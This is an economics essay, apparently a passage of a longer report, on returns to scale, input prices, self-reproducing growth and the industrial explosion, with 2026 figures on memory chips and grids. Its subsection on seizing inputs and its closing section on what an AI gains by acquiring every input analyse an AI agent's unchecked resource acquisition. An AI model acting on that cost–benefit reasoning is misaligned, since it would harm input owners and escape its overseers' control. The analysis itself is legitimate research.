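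Epoch AI argues that increasing returns must eventually end. With c = 1, every doubling of compute halves the compute needed for each unit of output, but producing an original token takes at least about one floating-point operation. A model with 500 billion parameters uses about 10^12 operations per token, so 40 halvings would reach that limit. The real limit must come much sooner, because no model with a handful of parameters can write useful text. Epoch AI therefore expects each task to have a level of training compute beyond which more training doesn't meaningfully help. From then on, a developer can only add copies, and returns to scale become constant again.

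### Learning by doing

Practice can raise output without a better design or a larger plant. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. *Wright's law* is the general form of this pattern:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

A 20 percent fall in unit cost per doubling means 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, a unit costs 11 percent of what the first one did. Engineers call the 20 percent the *learning rate*, which is unrelated to the learning rate in model training.

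Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper "The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing" brought the idea into growth theory. One of its examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by about 2 percent a year for 15 years without significant new investment.

This kind of learning depends on a producer's total output to date, whereas economies of scale depend on its current rate of output. A small plant can therefore learn a good deal by running for a long time, though a larger one learns faster. Extra output brings experience, which raises output further, so if two producers start together and one always uses twice the other's inputs, its output approaches 2.8 times the other's over time when b is 0.32.

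Measured learning rates are often close to Wright's. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found an average of 20 percent for seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik found that the price of lithium-ion battery cells fell by 20 percent each time the total market doubled between 1992 and 2016. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 percent each time total capacity has doubled since the 1970s.

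These rates do not show that practice caused the whole fall in costs. If production doubles every two years and unrelated research cuts costs by 11 percent a year, the data will show a learning rate of 20 percent even if nobody learns anything from production. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues compared forecasts for 62 technologies and found that Wright's law did only slightly better than a rule in which costs fall at a steady rate. Lower prices also increase sales, so falling costs cause some of the growth in production. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Trancik attributed much more of the fall in the cost of solar panels to research and larger factories than to practice.

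AI prices are falling too fast for practice to be a likely main cause. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for October, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. Ruiloba Portilla gives a median estimate of a 73-fold fall per year in the cost of reaching a given score on one group of benchmarks, and attributes the decline in inference prices to smaller models, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. A model with fixed weights also does not improve by being used. To improve it, its developer has to collect records of its work and train it on them, though every copy can then use what it learned.

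### Who captures the gain

An agent benefits from better designs only as far as it can use them, and its rivals may be able to use them too. Romer distinguishes rivalry from *excludability*, the owner's power to keep others from using something. General Electric claimed to have invested more than $200 million in the design of its turbine blades. When another firm obtained the drawings illicitly, General Electric could still make blades, but it lost some of its power to exclude others.

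The owner of a nonrival product has to charge more than the cost of one more copy, because otherwise nothing is left to pay for the design. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion exceeded its spending on inference compute by $1.8 billion, which was less than half of what it spent on research and development compute. Customers can get much of the benefit of a fixed cost when sellers compete.

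Firms also learn from each other's experience. Irwin and Klenow found that a chip maker learned three times as much from a unit it made itself as from a unit made by another firm, and that neither distance nor national borders made a difference. A firm with a tenth of the industry's output would still get three quarters of its learning from others. If it alone doubled its production, its effective experience would rise by 25 percent and its costs would fall by about 7 percent instead of 20 percent.

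Denain and Wu write that AI companies can learn from each other through publications and rumours, by training on a leading model's output or studying its behaviour, and simply by finding out that something is possible. They note Anthropic's report that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. Most research and development compute goes to finding out what works, so a company that learns from the leaders could avoid much of that work. It should then use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. MiniMax does use a larger share, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, so the evidence is inconclusive.

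A follower can sometimes avoid the cost of training entirely, because anyone with suitable chips can run a model whose weights are published. Epoch AI's June issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best of these models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January.

A small agent may therefore already get most of the increasing returns that come from the world's ideas, and gain little more of them by growing. Suppose an agent does 1 percent of the world's research and everyone shares their results. If it doubles all its inputs, world research effort rises by 1 percent, which eventually improves technology by about 0.3 percent on Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide estimate. The agent's output then rises by a factor of about 2.006, compared with the full factor of 2.5 for an agent that did all the world's research.

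## What it costs to acquire more of everything

Even under constant returns to scale, a firm that buys enough to push up the prices of its inputs pays more per unit of output as it grows. The size of the increase depends on how much more suppliers will sell at a higher price.

### Marginal outlay

*Supply elasticity*, written ε (epsilon), is the percentage rise in the quantity of an input offered for sale when its price rises by 1 percent. If ε is 2, sellers offer 2 percent more of the input when its price rises by 1 percent. If ε is 0.5, the price must rise by 2 percent for sellers to offer 1 percent more.

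Suppose one buyer takes the whole supply of an input, currently 100 units at £10 each, and ε is 1. To get a 101st unit, the buyer has to raise the price to £10.10. It pays £10.10 for the new unit and 10 pence more for each of the other 100, so its spending rises by £20.10, about twice the price. This extra spending on one more unit is the *marginal outlay*. For a price of p, it equals

p(1 + 1/ε)

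At ε = 0.5, each further unit costs three times the going price.

Most buyers share a market with others. For a buyer that takes a share s of the supply, the marginal outlay is

p · [1 + s/(ε + (1 − s)·η)]

where η (eta) is the percentage by which the other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. Take ε = 0.5 and suppose that the others never cut back. A buyer with 1 percent of the market then pays 1.02 times the price for its last unit, while a buyer with half the market pays twice the price. If η is 0.5, the larger buyer pays only 1.67 times the price, because it gets units that others have given up as well as newly made ones.

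### Output for each pound spent

Consider an operation that has constant returns to scale and is the only buyer of its inputs, all with the same ε. Twice the inputs produce twice the output. But the price rises in proportion to Q^(1/ε), where Q is the quantity of the bundle, so total spending rises in proportion to Q^(1 + 1/ε). Turning this round gives

output ∝ spending^(ε/(1 + ε))

If ε is 1, output grows only as the square root of spending.

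| Supply elasticity (ε) | Marginal outlay, relative to the price | Spending needed to double output | Output from 100 times the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | × 32 | × 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | × 8 | × 4.6 |
| 1 | 2 | × 4 | × 10 |
| 2 | 1.5 | × 2.8 | × 22 |
| 5 | 1.2 | × 2.3 | × 46 |
| No limit (fixed price) | 1 | × 2 | × 100 |

All six rows describe the same technology, and they differ only in how sharply the prices of inputs rise.

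Increasing returns can offset rising prices. In the "train once, deploy many" formula with c = 1, doubling both training and inference compute quadruples output. If ε for compute is 1, doubling compute also quadruples spending, so output rises in proportion to spending. If ε is 0.5, rising prices would outweigh the increasing returns, and output would grow only as the two-thirds power of spending.

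### The least elastic input

Real inputs have different supply elasticities. Suppose an operation needs chips and grid connections in fixed proportions and initially spends 90 percent of its budget on chips. It can buy any number of chips at a fixed price. It is the only buyer of connections, which have a supply elasticity (ε) of 0.5, so their price rises as the square of the quantity it buys.

| Output | Price of a connection | Cost per unit of output | Connections' share of the cost |
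|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | 10% |
| × 2 | × 4 | × 1.3 | 31% |
| × 5 | × 25 | × 3.4 | 74% |
| × 10 | × 100 | × 10.9 | 92% |

Producing ten times the output costs 109 times as much, and nearly all of that money goes to an input that was once a tenth of the budget. As the operation grows, the input with the lowest supply elasticity eventually accounts for most of the cost, even if it was cheap at the start.

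Substitution makes this much less severe. Suppose chips could partly replace connections, as in a Cobb–Douglas function with exponents of 0.75 for chips and 0.25 for connections. The buyer would again start out spending 90 percent of its budget on chips, because it limits its purchases of connections to keep their price down. Ten times the output would cost 16 times as much and take 16 times the chips but only 2.5 times the connections. A large buyer's balanced bundle therefore depends on marginal outlays rather than prices.

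Helium is a small input to chipmaking that is hard to replace. Chip factories use it to cool equipment and prevent contamination. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) finds that no current substitute works as well for advanced AI chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until strikes damaged its plants in 2026 and sent the market price up sharply. Chipmakers kept working by using up stocks and turning to other suppliers, but stocks run out, and a buyer trying to expand production tenfold would need far more helium than the stocks hold.

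### Poorer sites and rent

Prices may rise with quantity because the best sources are already in use. In Ricardo's example, three grades of land yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of wheat. Once farmers need even the worst grade, they will pay up to 20 quarters a year to use the best land and up to 10 to use the middle grade, since they would still keep the 80 quarters that the worst land yields. These payments are *rent* in Ricardo's sense, the amount by which better land's yield exceeds that of the worst land in use.

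A tenant of all three farms keeps 240 quarters after paying rent. An owner keeps 270, which is still less than the 300 that three farms of the best grade would yield. Data-centre sites differ in the same way. One may be beside a power line with spare capacity, and the next may need a new line across several counties.

This limits how much an agent could save by owning its suppliers. If suppliers' costs rise along the supply curve, part of what a buyer pays covers those costs and the rest is rent. An agent that owned every supplier would keep the rent, which would divide its total cost by 1 + 1/ε. With ε = 1, its cost would be half the buyer's at every level of output. But output would still grow only as the square root of spending, so doubling output would quadruple the cost.

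Prices can also jump because existing factories are at capacity, even though a new factory could produce at the old cost. Economists call the extra payment in this case a *quasi-rent*. It lasts until someone builds the new factory, so supply that is very inelastic over a few months can be elastic over several years. In the first table, doubling output takes 32 times the original spending when ε is 0.25, but only 2.8 times when ε is 2.

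### Memory chips in 2026

The AI industry's spending is now large enough to move several of these prices. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts capital spending by the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025, with a further 75 percent rise expected in 2026.

Memory prices have risen most sharply. The IEA reports that they rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. The market research company IDC gives smaller increases, of two to three times for DRAM (a computer's working memory) and 50 to 100 percent for the storage drives that businesses use. The two sets of figures probably cover different products and dates. For illustration, if a tenfold price rise had led suppliers to sell 25 percent more memory, ε would be only about 0.1, and a sole buyer's marginal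 outlay would be about 11 times the price.

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory. AI orders therefore displace more gigabytes of ordinary memory than they add of high-bandwidth memory. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that production can support at most about 25 gigawatts (GW) of new AI servers a year through 2027.

Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports IDC's December forecast, in which supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity. Some of those agreements may belong to other customers, but AI companies as a group are clearly large buyers of memory. A company that bought a tenth of the memory would bear only a small part of the price rise its orders caused. Its rivals and the makers of phones and computers would bear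 the rest.

Some of those other buyers are buying less memory. Smartphone shipments fell to 255.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, which IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes to the cost of memory. In the December forecast, shipments of phones priced below $200 drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. AI companies thus get part of their extra memory from supply that would otherwise have gone into phones, which corresponds to η in the formula for marginal outlay.

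A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, and forecasts of relief from high memory prices have slipped. In February 2026, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) of IDC expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027 and the average phone price to rise 14 percent that year. By December, IDC expected a 28.7 percent rise in phone prices and no relief until the second half of 2028, partly because manufacturers were likely to direct new capacity to AI and servers first. Demand has also kept growing, so new factories may add a good deal of memory without lowering its price, and the later forecast doesn't prove that supply fails to respond to price.

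### Packaging, power equipment and grids

Output of advanced chips in 2025 was first held back by a lack of capacity for *packaging*, the last stage of production, in which a manufacturer encloses a chip and connects it to power. Memory became a binding limit later that year. In November 2026, Morales (2026) drew on the IEA's latest outlook to argue in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the real bottleneck was power grids, not AI chips. An operator that outbids everyone for one scarce input can therefore soon run short of another.

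The table combines the two IEA publications' figures for memory and power.

| Input | Sign of scarcity | Time to add or obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Prices up about tenfold | About 2 years for a new factory |
| Transformers | Prices and waits rising | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | Orders up 70 percent in 2025 | About 5 years |
| Grid connections | Long queues in many places | Up to 5 to 10 years |

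Grid connections differ from memory because regulators often set the charge and the order of the queue. When demand exceeds supply, the wait grows instead of the price, and a developer may not be able to pay to move ahead. The formula for marginal outlay does not cover this case. The developer faces a delay, which is a form of serial time discussed earlier, in addition to any money spent on getting around the queue.

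Electricity is a different market from the equipment that delivers it. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, slightly more than 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, so the industry is a small buyer globally. In April, the IEA projected 950 TWh for 2030, and Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) puts the November projection at roughly 1,000. But the new demand is concentrated. Morales mentions 93 large "AI factories" with a projected combined capacity of about 50 GW. If they ran at full power all year, they would use about 440 TWh, nearly as much as all data centres did in 2025. One such site can be a very large buyer on its local grid.

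Growing demand for electricity does not necessarily raise its price. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, found this by comparing changes in demand and in real retail prices between 2019 and 2024 across US states, the European Union and Asia. New customers can lower the price per unit when power plants and lines have spare capacity, because the fixed cost is spread over more units, but they can raise it when capacity is tight and their demand forces new investment. The comparison ends before 2025, when electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent, so it is weak evidence about the present expansion.

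Rents for AI chips can fall sharply once supply catches up with demand. In "$2 H100s" (2024), the AI entrepreneur Eugene Cheah reported that Nvidia's H100 chip rented for about $8 an hour in 2023 and about $2 on some resale markets a year later. That drop can't be used to predict rents in 2026, because more expensive memory has raised the cost of making new chips.

### Ways to hold the cost down

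A long-term contract can separate the price of new units from the price of old ones. If the buyer in the first example had fixed the price of its 100 units at £10, the 101st would cost £10.10 instead of £20.10. A supplier may even accept a lower price for guaranteed sales, which make it easier to borrow money for a new factory. But the protection ends with the contract, and capacity promised to one buyer leaves less for the others.

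New factories raise ε, but their owners take a risk by building them, because a factory ordered during a boom opens about two years later and has to earn back its cost over many more. *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary on the agency's work, says manufacturers are cautious about adding capacity and expects them to expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones. Buyers could take on some of the risk by paying in advance, but capital, like other inputs, becomes harder to get in large amounts. The IEA expects the big data-centre companies to invest almost all the cash from their operations in 2026. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025, and investors have grown more wary of the sums involved.

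Experience lowers costs, and better designs also reduce the quantity an operator has to buy. For a large buyer, buying less also lowers the price. If ε is 1 and a new design halves the inputs needed for a given output, their price also halves, so spending falls by three quarters. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But video generation and the work of AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text, and total consumption has kept rising. Memory use per machine has also risen. Leading AI chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023, and the IEA expects them to have more than 1,000 by 2027.

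A buyer can also make an input for itself. Data-centre developers in the United States are planning their own gas-fired power stations to avoid waiting for the grid. The IEA calculates that a reliable station of this kind needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, because it has no grid to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. The wait for gas turbines is about five years. *The IEA Weighs in* counts 5.6 GW under construction out of the 70 GW of onsite capacity that developers have proposed. Making an input replaces its price with the prices of the things that go into it, so the saving depends on whether those things are easier to get. An agent that made its own inputs at every stage would be running a growth process, which the next section covers.

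### Taking inputs without paying

An agent might try to seize inputs instead of buying them. It would avoid the market price, but it would have to overcome the owners' resistance, guard what it took and repair any damage. Each further seizure would probably also be harder, since the agent would take the least defended sites first and its victims would prepare for the next attempt. A conflict can destroy a large share of supply. The strikes on Qatar's helium plants removed about a third of the world's production for a time, although nobody carried them out to capture helium.

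Seizing inputs can also reduce their future supply. A captured chip factory still needs trained staff, replacement parts and a steady supply of materials from other firms, which have little reason to deliver to an owner that doesn't pay. Companies would also hesitate to build new factories that the agent might take next. An agent that needed only the existing chips might accept this, but one that wanted to keep expanding would be reducing the supply of inputs it needed later.

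## Using output to produce more inputs

A firm that buys its inputs can grow only as fast as others will sell to it, but an operation that makes its own can add part of its output to the chips, machines and power stations that produced it. It can then repeat the process with the larger stock. Whether its growth speeds up, stays steady or slows down depends on the returns to scale of the inputs it can produce.

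### Three growth paths

Let K stand for the whole stock of producible inputs, held in fixed proportions. Suppose the operation reinvests all its output, nothing wears out, and output is K^a. The stock then grows according to

dK/dt = K^a

where dK/dt is the amount added per unit of time. The table starts from K = 1. One unit of time is how long the original stock would take to produce a copy of itself at its original rate.

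| Returns | Equation | Solution | Time for first doubling | Time to reach 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | dK/dt = K | K = e^t | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| Increasing | dK/dt = K² | K = 1/(1 − t) | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| One fixed factor | dK/dt = K^0.8 | K = (1 + t/5)^5 | 0.74 | 15 |

Under constant returns, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. With dK/dt = K², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting from K = 1, the doubling times are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so K becomes infinite at t = 1. No real stock can become infinite, so something missing from the equation must slow growth before then.

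The exponent 0.8 comes from the four-input example, where the exponents on compute, data and energy sum to 0.8 and the fourth input stays fixed. Each doubling then takes about 15 percent longer than the last. Growth never stops, but K rises only as the fifth power of time. Anyone who watched only the first doubling could easily mistake this for exponential growth. The difference is obvious after 20 doublings, which take 75 units of time instead of the 14 they would take with exponential growth.

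Wear and tear makes a fixed factor more restrictive. If a tenth of the stock, K, wears out per unit of time, constant returns still allow exponential growth, at a rate of 0.9 instead of 1. With the fixed factor, replacing worn-out stock eventually takes all the output, and K stops growing at 100,000. If the operation also consumes half its output, K stops growing at 3,125.

Cunningham and colleagues describe feedback loops using a *total elasticity*, which corresponds to the exponent a. It is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when the level of technology rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates without outside help if the total elasticity is above 1. They do not assume that the elasticity stays constant, so a loop can accelerate for a while and then slow down.

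### The closure condition

Constant returns produce lasting exponential growth only if the operation can make more of every essential input, a requirement called *closure*. The mathematician John von Neumann built closure into a growth model, published in English in 1945, in which an economy makes all its goods from other goods. The model gives the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow while keeping its proportions constant.

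In a simplified version, each year's output has three uses:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × capital stock

Suppose producing £1 of output a year uses 40p of materials and 10p of replacement equipment, and requires a capital stock worth 80p. The remaining 50p can expand the stock by 62.5 percent a year, doubling it in about 1.1 years. With many goods, the equation must hold for each one, and the fastest growth requires a particular mix of industries.

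*The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) applies this method to the United States. It uses 2017 government data on what 398 industries buy from one another, together with figures for their equipment and buildings. It assumes that robots costing $30,000 each, and computers to control them, replace all workers, but that technology does not otherwise improve. With construction delays and more expensive mining included, output doubles every 1.2 years if plants run as hard as they would in a national emergency. Running every plant around the clock shortens this to nine months. In an example where people consume part of the output, the doubling times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

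Current economies grow far more slowly because they cannot manufacture workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that more factories are of little use today without people to staff them. Economies therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces worn-out equipment.

The short doubling times apply to an economy that has already shifted towards machinery, metals and construction. Starting from today's industries, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two.

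The calculation also depends on which inputs the data cover. It counts equipment and buildings as capital but not land, so it assumes that suitable sites remain available. Commenters on the post also doubted that producers could expand advanced chip factories so quickly. The reply was that chips are a small share of the capital required and that building more capacity can compensate for long lead times, though the calculation could miss a bottleneck within a broad industry. As with grid connections, a cheap input can still hold back growth if it is hard to expand or replace.

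### The industrial explosion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term *industrial explosion* for a rapid, sustained acceleration of physical production. They expect it once AI and robots can do almost all skilled human work, including building more robots, factories and power stations. Based on how quickly people build factories and robots today, they suggest output could double every few years or even every few months.

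One example is a set of automated factories that can build an equal number of new ones in two years. If three quarters of them work on expansion, the number grows by 75 percent every two years and doubles about every two and a half. In another example, a robot costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, and works five times as many hours as an employee paid $50,000 a year. It pays for itself in less than six months.

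A payback time is a poor guide to how quickly a whole economy can reproduce itself. The robots in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* would pay for themselves in about six weeks at current wages, yet the economy in that calculation takes at least nine months to double. More robots need more factories, machines and materials to work with, and as robots become common, the value of each one's work would fall.

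MacAskill and Moorhouse think much faster growth may eventually be possible, with doubling times of days or weeks. They note that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week in ideal conditions, despite having brains, digestive systems and limbs. But people supply the food for laboratory flies, whereas industry would have to mine, refine and transport its own materials. The fly example is therefore evidence that complex machinery can copy itself quickly when its inputs arrive ready to use, but not that a closed economy could grow that fast.

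*The industrial explosion* describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The extra output would provide many of the tools needed to build the first robot factories. The second stage is robot factories that copy themselves about once a year, and the third is very small machines that can build almost anything.

### Chips that make chips

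If production also has increasing returns, reinvestment leads to accelerating growth. Epoch AI illustrates this with an imaginary economy whose only capital is computer chips, run by AIs that can make more of them. Output follows the earlier formula I · T^c for inference and training compute. A share q of the chips trains models and the rest run them:

dK/dt = (1 − q)·K·T^c

dT/dt = q·K

K is the number of chips and T is the training compute accumulated so far. Epoch AI's example sets c = 1 and q = 1/2, with K and T both starting at 1. The equations then have an exact solution, in which the number of chips becomes infinite at t = π (about 3.14). The first four doublings take 1.05, 0.65, 0.43 and 0.30 units of time.

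Epoch AI says informally that each doubling of K also doubles T, which would double the growth rate when c = 1. In the exact solution, T builds up over time, so it eventually grows only as the square root of K, and each doubling of K then raises the growth rate by about 41 percent. That is still enough for K to become infinite in a finite time.

Epoch AI assumes that chips in this economy need no power, silicon or factories, so output can be used to produce every input. It also assumes that chips never wear out and that the AIs consume nothing. Epoch AI calls these assumptions unrealistic and presents the model as an illustration of a tendency. Even in the model, growth would stop accelerating once further training no longer improved the AIs. Growth would then be exponential, because more chips would still produce proportionally more output.

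### Tasks that still need people

An economy is not closed if people must still do some of its essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, examined how much such tasks could slow growth. In their model, either machines or people can do each task, but one task is a poor substitute for another (σ = 0.3). They call the tasks "weak links" because total output depends heavily on whichever tasks are done least productively. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but does not make its owner 100 million times as productive.

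Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output. If it became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, total output would rise by less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3. Even infinite productivity in all work that people do with their minds, about a third of output, would raise total output by less than a fifth.

Jones and Tonetti then add a feedback loop. Output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. They run the model with two rates of improvement, one based on the US private sector as a whole and the other on the computer industry.

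| | Private sector | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement at tasks, compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Strength of the feedback loop (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Result | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | Growth near 10% by 2040, explosion around 2060 |

Φ plays the same role as the exponent a in the earlier equations. Jones and Tonetti use dX/dt = g·X^Φ as a simple approximation, where g is the initial growth rate. When Φ is above 1, X becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1)·g) years. With Φ = 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2 percent, that takes about 23 years. In the full model, it takes about 40 years, because people remain necessary for some tasks for much of that time.

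The explosion happens only if machines can eventually do every essential task. If 5 percent of tasks always needed people, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

Binder is more optimistic about the same situation. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Jones and Tonetti's figure of 3.6 leaves out this movement of workers. With it included, their formula would allow output to grow about 72-fold, if people did all the tasks at first and were equally good at each. Output still reaches a limit in both calculations. At one doubling a year, a 20-fold expansion would take a little over four years, and Binder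 expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

The model's data on automation are weak. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when automation happened. If the true rate of automation were half what they estimated, their minimum estimate of machines' advantage in the private sector would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

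Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises an earlier version of the model for assuming that new ideas improve machines across all tasks, when companies would have strong reasons to concentrate research on the bottlenecks. The model also does not separate progress in AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. Coey also suggests adding a growing stock of digital workers, since slow-growing human labour is the main drag on growth.

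These changes would probably speed up the feedback loop, but Coey suggests them and has not modeled them. Directing research at a bottleneck also helps only if research can remove it. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, give results from a newer run of the model. Growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040, while the slow case hardly changes, so the choice between the two cases matters far more than this revision.

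### Intelligence and physical capital

*(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* argues that the returns to intelligence flatten out. It divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. AI grows as fast as computing, but physical capital and human labour do not. Because the price of AI falls faster than that of physical capital, automation takes over intelligence tasks first, and people move towards physical work. In the paper's main simulation, wages rise at first and later fall.

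Suppose AI grows tenfold a year and physical capital grows by 3 percent a year, with equal weights and σ = 0.5. Output rises by 87 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the second, 4 percent in the third and 3.1 percent in the fourth, by which point it is growing about as slowly as physical capital.

This result assumes that AI does not speed up the production of physical capital. If robots could double the stock of machines and buildings every year, output would also double every year in the long run. The saturation argument is therefore convincing for an AI that can only add intelligence, but it does not rule out rapid growth in a closed economy that makes its own machines.

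### Better software on fixed hardware

The software intelligence explosion described earlier would avoid the delays of building factories. But the numbers of chips and human researchers would stay fixed, so the loop would have to overcome the diminishing returns caused by both.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli shows that an intelligence explosion requires progress in both *capability*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency*, the research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour.

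Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating:

- *Efficiency returns* are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.
- *Capability returns* are the number of times the ceiling imposed by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

The main estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07. This is the logarithm of efficiency's recent annual growth factor (about 2.5) divided by the logarithm of research staff's (about 2.4). For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which doubled every 131 days after 2023, and attributes 46 percent of their growth to better software. In his model, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

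Both estimates are above 1, but the 95 percent intervals are wide (0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability). Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence.

Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations, so using METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months would raise capability returns further but change the overall result little. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest progress had one.

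An explosion could also begin with growth accelerating very slowly. With efficiency returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate of technology by only about 5 percent, so the growth rate would take about 14 such doublings to double.

The model leaves out some likely bottlenecks because it counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and for training new models. If large experiments are as hard to replace as some of the evidence from AI companies suggests, both conditions could hold without causing an explosion. Other omissions make an explosion look less likely than it may be. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient, and AI never automates all research tasks in the model. The growth rates also come from different periods, which matters a good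 deal because the central estimate is so close to 1.

### Physical ceilings

Even a closed economy with robot workers would eventually run short of inputs it cannot make. Oil could be one of the first. Binder estimates that cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. The economy would still grow if it replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, but at today's costs its doubling time would lengthen to nearly two years.

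Sunlight allows a much larger expansion. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people produce energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Capturing all that sunlight would allow a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13 doublings. Shortages of materials would force design changes long before that. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a hundredfold increase using current solar technology would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, roughly three times the known and estimated deposits. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, since an aluminium cable carries the same current at about half the weight.

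Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If world energy use rose a thousandfold and came from nuclear power, the extra heat would equal about a sixth of the sunlight Earth absorbs. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth would have to become about 4 percent hotter, or roughly 10°C, to shed the extra heat, before counting further climate effects. Solar panels add less heat because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight, but they take up more land.

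Land can run out quickly. If an industry occupied 1 percent of the world's land and always used the same area per unit of output, it would need all the land before its output had doubled seven times. Taller buildings, better designs and building at sea would postpone the limit.

Expanding into space would raise these ceilings. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing 0.1 percent of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would increase energy use more than a billionfold, or about 31 doublings from today's level. Using the Sun's entire output with no losses would add only 13 more. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that limit in about 44 years.

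Because nothing travels faster than light, the territory an expanding civilisation could reach in t years is at most a sphere with a radius of t light years, whose volume grows with the cube of time. The growth equation is dK/dt = K^(2/3), because new territory becomes available only at the surface of the sphere. After 1,000 years, the next doubling of the volume would take at least 260 years. The number of stars within reach would eventually grow even more slowly than the volume, because most of the galaxy's stars lie in a disc only about 1,000 light years thick. Exponential growth in energy and materials would therefore have to end, however well the economy could copy itself, though better designs could still get more from each unit of energy.

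## What an AI would gain by acquiring every input

Because compute has diminishing returns, an AI that added only compute would eventually gain less from another chip than the chip cost. If it also acquired more data and energy, it would restore much of compute's marginal product and could have reason to expand for far longer. Scarcity of some essential input might still make the AI stop early, but diminishing returns to compute alone don't imply that it would.

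### Everything except time

In the original four-input example, compute and data each have a weight of 0.3, and energy and time each have a weight of 0.2. Suppose output starts at 1, and an AI with a deadline multiplies its compute, data and energy by the same factor but gets no extra time.

| Change in inputs | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute × 1,024 | 1.43 | 8 | 106 |
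| Compute, data and energy × 2 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.77 |
| Compute, data and energy × 10 | 3.57 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Compute, data and energy × 1,024 | 4.98 | 256 | 666 |
| Unlimited compute, data and energy | 5 | No limit | No limit |

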